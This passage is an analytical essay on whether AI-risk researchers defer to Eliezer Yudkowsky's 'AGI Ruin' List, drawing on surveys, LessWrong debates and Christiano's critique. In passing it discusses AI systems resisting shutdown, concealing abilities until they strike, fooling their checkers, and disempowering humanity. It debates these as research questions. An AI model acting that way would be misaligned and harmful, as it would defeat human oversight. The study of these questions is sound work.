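A different kind of survey asks whether people who worry about AI know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, which the List takes for granted.

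About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's opening summary gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation with agreement that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI was a little stronger, at −0.30.

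Field also compared people by how well they knew scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 25 people, so the 15% is about four of them.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. If so, the charge of deference is almost the reverse of the truth, since the people who know the arguments best would be the most worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A person can also learn the term "instrumental convergence" and come to believe that AI is dangerous from the same essay, taking both on the author's authority. And the ten or so safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited from a single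 fellowship programme, knew the terms and were the most concerned, so they alone could account for part of the correlation between familiarity and concern.

About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered this question and the one about instrumental convergence, at least 40% of them agreed while having at most heard of the concept. They may have been trusting someone else's judgment. But 51% of the sample expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them had presumably met the idea, or thought of it, without the name. It is also easy to agree that researchers should be concerned.

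One part of Field's study comes closer to testing whether experts defer to authority. He gave each participant one of four passages at random. In one, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fears about alignment. Another was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants liked Russell's passage best, but no passage clearly changed anyone's opinions. If these experts readily deferred to eminent colleagues, Russell's passage should have had more effect. A single short passage is a weak test, though, and people inside the safety field might respond differently to someone they already admire.

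More recent numbers for the safety field come from a summit on existential risk, whose organisers asked attendees in February 2026 for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and the extremes were 5% and 95%. This spread is again evidence against simple copying of Yudkowsky's number, but not against the subtler version of the charge that the belief is borrowed.

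A critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion and had given them memos by its most prominent members. An organiser agreed that the group was selected, but thought that many people had answered before they saw the memos. Selection can make a group agree even if nobody defers. Emrik gave the example of philosophers of religion, about 70% of whom accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. Many philosophers of religion presumably chose the subject because they already believed. Similarly, people who think AI will probably be harmless seldom make a career of preventing catastrophe, so the median at such a summit would be high even if everybody there thought for themselves.

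The organisers didn't ask whom people deferred to. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid relying on other people's opinions. That is a sensible way to collect independent views, but it means the interviews, from 2023 and early 2024, can't show how much those experts usually defer. A better survey would ask people for two estimates of the probability of doom, one that takes other people's opinions into account and one that leaves them out. If belief in AI catastrophe is borrowed, many estimates should fall when people leave out what the prominent pessimists think.

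### People who read the List and rejected it

Deference can't explain why some researchers became less worried after studying the List closely. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, told Yudkowsky that reading it had made him think alignment was *easier*. He had already allowed for a strong case from Yudkowsky, so he was relieved to find no new kind of obstacle. Finding none was reassuring only if Yudkowsky would have known about anything worse, so Turner was treating him as an expert even though his own estimate moved away from Yudkowsky's.

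Turner also objected in detail to point 19, the claim that nobody knows how to make a system care about the world itself. He answered that human beings do this all the time. Children stay fond of animals after they learn that animals are made of cells, and few people stop loving their families when they study physics. The human genome can't contain a description of a dog or a parent, so he thinks it must produce these attachments with fairly crude reward signals. If so, a working mechanism exists, and researchers can look for it.

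A commenter replied that this shows only half of what developers need. Humans do end up caring about things in the world, the commenter argued, but nobody chose which things, while an AI's makers have to choose the target and hit it. Turner didn't have a full answer, and he conceded that evolution, strictly speaking, had failed to align humans with genetic fitness. He may be wrong about point 19, but he wasn't deferring to anyone. Another commenter said they understood the List pretty well and rejected several parts of it because they thought it was wrong about how learning produces values.

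A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research privately wrote down their disagreements with the List when it came out. Christiano's reply appeared about two weeks later, and the student compared it with their own notes. Eleven objections appeared in both. For example, Christiano and the student both thought that Yudkowsky underrates what people can learn before the first critical try, that his claims about how systems behave outside their training are too sloppy, and that other researchers hadn't written such a list because they didn't think it would be especially helpful.

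The student also raised objections that Christiano hadn't. One, which a DeepMind respondent also made, was that no other field works the way point 39 describes. Another, against both Christiano and Yudkowsky, was that companies might have to solve some alignment problems just to sell their products, because nobody can use an AI to run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things.

This is good but imperfect evidence that someone who wasn't a well-known researcher could assess the List without waiting for a more senior critic. Nobody else saw the student's private list before Christiano published his, and the student decided which points matched. The student may also have learned some of the objections from Christiano's earlier writing, in which case the two lists weren't fully independent.

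Yudkowsky asked why the student had kept the list private. The main reason was that turning it into a proper post would have taken a lot of work. The student was also afraid of looking like a self-important newcomer, expected someone more established to write a better reply, and was so angry about the List that a reply might have sounded harsher than intended. Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky. One said that when such a respected person writes a long, angry post about how useless everyone's work is, people stop proposing ideas. Another thought that people who disagreed with him on LessWrong had to meet a much higher standard than those who agreed.

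If they are right, the field looks more deferential in public than it is, because some people who disagree keep quiet. Their silence can also increase deference, since newcomers who see few objections may conclude that there aren't any. One newcomer told Garfinkel that they had wondered why hardly anyone disputed confident predictions of doom, and had attributed it to reverence for Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky thought that fear of speaking first might work in both directions. He said it would also explain why the tone of discussion changed so quickly after he said openly that everyone was going to die. Other people would already have been very pessimistic, and he would only have made it easier to admit. Garfinkel had attributed the same change to deference. Neither had estimates from the same people before and after "Death with Dignity", which could have shown whether Yudkowsky changed their minds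 or only what they were willing to say.

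## Whether the complaints support the charge of deference

Nowhere in the closing points of the List does Yudkowsky say that people believe in AI catastrophe because they trust him. A critic who wants to draw that conclusion from his complaints has to add some steps, roughly like this:

1. The pessimists report that few other people could have originated their arguments.
2. The pessimists are well placed to know.
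3. Whoever could not have originated an argument does not understand it.
4. Whoever believes an argument's conclusion without understanding the argument is deferring.
5. So belief that AI catastrophe is likely is largely deference.

### What the pessimists can know about other people

Step 1 is close to true, but it overstates how many pessimists make this complaint. Yudkowsky does make it. Soares instead complained about where researchers put their effort, and he said several of them were attacking the right problem.

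The step also treats many arguments as one. Christiano counts about twenty technical difficulties in the List. If the chances were independent, a person with a 90% chance of thinking of each one unprompted would have only about a 12% chance of thinking of all twenty. So somebody could fail Yudkowsky's test and still originate nearly all of these arguments. Some of them may not be very hard to find. One commenter, who had first heard of instrumental convergence that day, wrote that one of the first examples they thought of was an AI destroying anything that might stop it, including humans. The commenter was prompted by the general idea, so this is only a weak example of originating an argument.

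Yudkowsky has some basis for judging how rare the ability is. By June 2022 he had worked on the problem for twenty-one years, and he writes in *AGI Ruin* that he "tried really really hard to replace" himself before his health got worse. Years of looking for a successor gave him better evidence of a shortage than the mere fact that nobody has written a list. Christiano also agrees with part of the complaint, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that relatively few researchers are working effectively on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk.

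But Yudkowsky calls the ability opaque to him, and someone who can't describe what he is looking for may fail to recognise it. He has also held other people to a very high standard before. In a passage from about 2005 that Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky wrote that he knew people who had understood his theory of general intelligence on the first try and could fill in gaps from a few hints, but who still lacked the ability to work on an AI project. At the time he thought a few brilliant people could build an AGI with a later version of the theory. They didn't, and Garfinkel, who has read only part of Yudkowsky's technical work from that period, has the impression that it hasn't been much use to AI development. If Yudkowsky overrated the theory, he may also have misjudged who was good enough to build on it.

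Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky has any special expertise in how research makes progress. One of his examples is Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson.

A critic faces a bigger difficulty with step 2. Even someone who could judge perfectly who was able to write the List would be judging only ability, whereas the charge is about why people hold their beliefs. Yudkowsky can't easily tell from what his colleagues publish which of them would change their minds if he changed his.

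### Inventing, understanding and trusting

Step 3 is false. Huxley could assess natural selection without having thought of it, and students routinely understand proofs they could never have invented. Failing to originate an argument is some evidence of not understanding it, because people who can originate an argument presumably understand it, but the evidence is very weak when few people have that ability.

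Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 readers understand the List, and that 25 of those 500 could have written it. Of the 975 who couldn't, 475 still understand it. Learning that a reader couldn't have written the List therefore lowers the chance that they understand it from 50% to about 49%. If only one of the 1,000 could have written it, the chance hardly falls at all. So the fewer people there are who, like Yudkowsky, could have written the List, the less we can learn from his complaint about whether everybody else understands it.

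He doesn't seem to have believed step 3 himself. In 2005 he described people who understood his theory and could complete parts of it before he explained them, but he still thought they couldn't do the work.

If people who couldn't have originated the arguments for AI catastrophe don't understand them, then most of the critics don't either, because few people who think AI will be safe could have originated those arguments. The critics would then have rejected arguments they don't understand, presumably relying on somebody else's opinion that the arguments are wrong.

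Step 4 is closer to the truth but has exceptions. A reader might worry about AI because they think the coffee-fetching machine resists being switched off out of fear of death. They have misunderstood the argument, but they aren't relying on anyone else's judgment. Others may expect catastrophe because they distrust technology companies, or because of a different argument they do understand.

People can also understand an argument and defer anyway. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen says he did this when he chose his research. So a critic can't tell who is deferring just from who understands the argument.

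Many people probably judge some claims for themselves and defer on others. One reader who reviewed the List on LessWrong called it solid and recommended rereading all of it about every year and a half. The reader also said their professional background made them much better at evaluating the closing section, about the safety field, than the technical sections. This reader may have good reasons of their own for thinking the field is failing, while taking Yudkowsky's word for some of the reasons alignment is hard.

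### The people the complaints describe

Even if steps 1 to 4 were true, step 5 wouldn't follow. The complaints are mainly about safety researchers, most of whom don't share the pessimists' confidence. The charge of deference is about people who do share it, and they may be quite different.

Suppose a field has a hundred researchers, of whom fifteen are nearly certain of catastrophe and ten could have originated the arguments for it. The number of nearly certain researchers who couldn't have originated the arguments could be anywhere from five, if all ten are among the fifteen, to fifteen, if none are. A complaint about the whole field is compatible with either extreme.

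If Yudkowsky is literally right that only one person could have done it, then at least fourteen of the fifteen couldn't have, which mostly closes this gap. But the critic would still need step 3 to infer deference from that. The literal claim also has the most evidence against it, including the DeepMind researcher's statement that they had often written the arguments they agreed with.

Several of the other complaints are plainly about people who disagree with the pessimists. Soares criticised researchers who had heard about the sharp left turn and kept working on other things, and Yudkowsky criticised organisations that ignored his pleas for a plan. These people may still have borrowed a lower estimate of the risk from somebody, but the complaints aren't evidence of that.

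The complaints also leave out many of the people the critics have in mind. Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, whereas Yudkowsky wrote mostly about who can do foundational research and who can judge its quality. Even if he is completely right about the researchers, that doesn't show whether newcomers defer heavily or think for themselves.

One participant in a 2025 forum debate about MIRI recalled that most members of their college effective altruism group were worried about AI well before most machine learning experts were. The members therefore weren't deferring to those experts. They may have been deferring to Yudkowsky, or they may have read the arguments and been convinced, and Yudkowsky's opinion of alignment researchers doesn't show which.

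### Four explanations of the complaints

If the complaints don't establish deference, there are at least four possible reasons why Yudkowsky made them:

| Explanation | What we should also see | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Other people defer | Believers' estimates follow those of the people they trust | A few people say they have deferred, but estimates vary widely |
| Others understand the arguments but couldn't have originated them | People find errors in the arguments soon after meeting them | A graduate student and Christiano separately raised many of the same objections |
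| Others could have written the List but saw no reason to | These people publish comparable work on problems they prefer | Hubinger's audit found earlier versions of some points, and Christiano's organisation had published similar ones |
| Yudkowsky overrates his own uniqueness | He discounts comparable work by other people | When Hubinger added difficulties to the List, Yudkowsky said he had been after more central ones |

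More than one of these explanations can be true. Hubinger might have been able to write most of the List, the student might only have been able to criticise it, and some newcomer might believe all of it on trust, while Yudkowsky might overrate himself compared with Hubinger. Yudkowsky's challenge to write a better list of corrigibility principles might have helped distinguish between the explanations, but it ended without a verdict.

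An example with invented numbers shows how little the complaint helps to distinguish the explanations. Suppose a reader starts by giving each of the four a 25% chance of being the main one. The reader thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Yudkowsky would complain if other people mostly deferred, and about the same probability if they mostly understood arguments they couldn't have originated, because in both cases nobody else would write the List. The reader thinks he would be less likely to complain if his colleagues were capable but busy, since he would probably have noticed their ability, and more likely to complain if he overrates himself.

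To update, they multiply each starting probability by the probability of the complaint, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. Next they learn that several people who believe in the danger have found real errors in the arguments for it. They think this had a probability of only 0.1 if believers mostly defer, and 0.5 under each of the other explanations:

| Main explanation | At the start | Probability of the complaint | After the complaint | After believers find errors |
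|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others defer | 25% | 0.6 | 25% | 6% |
| Others understand but couldn't have originated | 25% | 0.6 | 25% | 31% |
| Others saw no reason to write it | 25% | 0.3 | 12.5% | 16% |
| Yudkowsky overrates himself | 25% | 0.9 | 37.5% | 47% |

With these numbers, the complaint doesn't change the probability of deference. With other numbers, that probability would rise or fall a bit. But as long as the complaint is equally probable under deference and understanding, it can't make one more probable relative to the other. The errors do help distinguish the two, because a person who finds a mistake in an argument must have examined it.

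Another test would be whether believers held firm if Yudkowsky became optimistic without explaining why. If they would hold firm with probability 0.8 when they understand the arguments and 0.2 when they defer to him, then seeing them hold firm would multiply the odds of understanding over deference by four, and seeing them follow him would divide those odds by four. This test could therefore support the critic, but quoting point 41 doesn't show how believers would respond.

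Neither observation is conclusive. People can hold firm out of stubbornness, or because they were really deferring to Soares, and the errors they find may not be errors. Christiano is a good example of a believer who finds what he considers errors. He thinks AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but he rejects Yudkowsky's stories in which a system conceals its abilities while it waits to strike, because developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and that training selects against systems that hold back. This is good evidence that he didn't borrow his belief in serious danger, but he isn't nearly certain of doom, so it is no evidence about people who are.

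Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he was calling it virtually certain. Most of the safety field has not followed him that far. He gave reasons for his view, so even someone who did follow him may have been persuaded by them rather than deferring to him.

An easier test doesn't require Yudkowsky to change his mind. Benson-Tilsen argued in *Dangers of deference*, written in September 2022, that people who take opinions from others lack the detailed content that produced those opinions, so they can't update them correctly on new evidence. Researchers could show believers a new result, such as an AI agent that accepts correction in the middle of a long task, and ask whether it should change their estimate and why. Someone who had reconstructed the argument about corrigibility could say whether it applied to this kind of system, while someone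 who had taken the conclusion on trust would probably have to wait for Yudkowsky's opinion. The researchers would have to choose results that he hadn't yet commented on.

### Confession or self-praise

An advocate gains little by saying that his allies don't understand his arguments, so such a complaint would deserve extra weight. If Yudkowsky had written that most people who agree with him are only taking his word for it, that would be strong evidence of deference.

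He wrote that nobody else could have produced the arguments. This does him some harm, because it suggests that he has less independent support than he seems to, but he is also praising himself highly. He would probably write the same thing if he were sincerely mistaken about how special he is, so his sincerity is very little evidence that the claim is true.

The praise also has practical consequences, because if only one person can do this work, that person's time and health are extremely valuable. In the debate under Garfinkel's post, one participant asked whether there should be an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, and guessed that, on Yudkowsky's own view, improving his health and project management might matter a thousand times more than all other alignment work. Ngo thought this was perhaps uncharitable and doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made so large a claim. Yudkowsky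 may never have thought about the complaint in this way, but he clearly could gain from it as well as lose.

Yudkowsky's harshness doesn't necessarily make him less credible. One reader said they would want to take a plan to him before anyone else, because he so obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive that they could tell what he cared about. But other readers thought he was driving people away, and even the admiring reviewer who recommended regular rereading considered his references to himself a faux pas.

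One part of point 41 does look like a real admission. Yudkowsky says he tried to replace himself and failed, which is unflattering for someone who has spent years writing to teach people how to think. But this suggests that the ability to originate such arguments is hard to pass on, not that the people he taught believed them without understanding them.

### A dilemma for the pessimists

Even if the complaints don't support the charge of deference, they are a problem for the pessimists whether or not ordinary educated readers can judge the arguments for catastrophe.

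If only a few people can judge the risk for themselves, everyone else must defer to one of them or withhold judgement, and the pessimists can hardly object when they do. Deferring wouldn't bring most people to near-certainty, because the people most likely to be among those few disagree with each other. Garfinkel suggests that it might be better, though far from ideal, to give a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable time thinking about AI risk. He warns that this average may be too high, since the group may attract people who are already worried. Even so, it would almost certainly be well below 99.5%.

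People can withhold judgement about the arguments and still act. Sabien pointed out in the 2025 exchange that nuclear physicists don't differ drastically about what will happen inside a reactor. He thought it was alarming in itself that AI experts differ so much about whether an invention will kill everyone. An ordinary person can accept this without being able to judge anything in the List. The disagreement is a good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 99%.

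If ordinary educated readers *can* judge the arguments, it matters very little that they couldn't have originated them, and the complaints don't undermine anyone's belief. But the pessimists would then also have to take seriously the many able people who have studied the arguments without becoming nearly certain of doom. They couldn't dismiss Christiano, Hubinger and most of the DeepMind team as having failed to understand.

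The pessimists' best reply is that many people may be able to check an argument that very few can extend. A reader could confirm that the known plans for making AI safe have serious flaws, even though few researchers could find the flaw in next year's plan or propose a better one. If so, the pessimists could, without contradiction, ask the public to weigh their case and complain that hardly anyone can do the research.

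The reply assumes that checking is much easier than inventing, which alignment researchers dispute. John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get this intuition from a particular kind of problem, such as guessing a password, where a solution is easy to check once you have it. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP and define it by how easy the solutions are to check, so examples from it don't show that checking is easier in general. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether *any* given program will stop.

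In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that most of his other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's if he believed that solutions are generally easy to check, as he takes Christiano to believe. A critic of that post replied that the claim is only that checking is easier than inventing, not that it is easy. A buyer may fail to notice a refrigerator's flaws, but that counts against the claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

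Yudkowsky doubts that people could check a powerful AI's plans, but he can consistently think that they can check the List. In point 30 he worries about a system that knows things its checkers don't and may be trying to fool them. The List, by contrast, was written by a human being who wrote down his reasons and presumably isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Some parts of the List are much easier to check than others. If Yudkowsky says that a particular plan will fail, he can point to the flaw and a reader can see whether it is there, but he can't point to anything comparable to show that *every* plan anyone could produce in time will fail. A reader could confirm the flaws in nine plans and still know little about the tenth. Yudkowsky would answer that the plans fail for the same few underlying reasons, but then the reader has to judge whether those reasons apply to plans that don't exist yet.

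Christiano makes a similar objection. He says that judging whether a line of research will succeed requires considering all the ways future researchers might fill in the details to make it work. He thinks Yudkowsky is suitably open-minded about the ways future AI systems might find to cause trouble, but much less so about what future humans might think of. So the reply works well for the claim that present plans are dangerous, but poorly for the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. Most readers can't check that no adequate plan will turn up, so if they believe it, they are probably relying on someone else's judgement.

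Yudkowsky also makes the reply harder to use by claiming, in point 41, that the ability to notice and fix the flaws in his analysis is the same as the ability to have written it. Taken literally, this means that readers who couldn't have written the List can't find its mistakes, so they can't properly check it. If they accept it, they are trusting him. This is the only complaint that would support the charge of deference if it were true.

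He may have meant only subtle flaws that take original work to find. But within days, readers who didn't claim to have originated the arguments proposed corrections, some of which matched ones that Christiano made separately. If any of the readers' corrections are right, more people can find mistakes in the List than could have written it.
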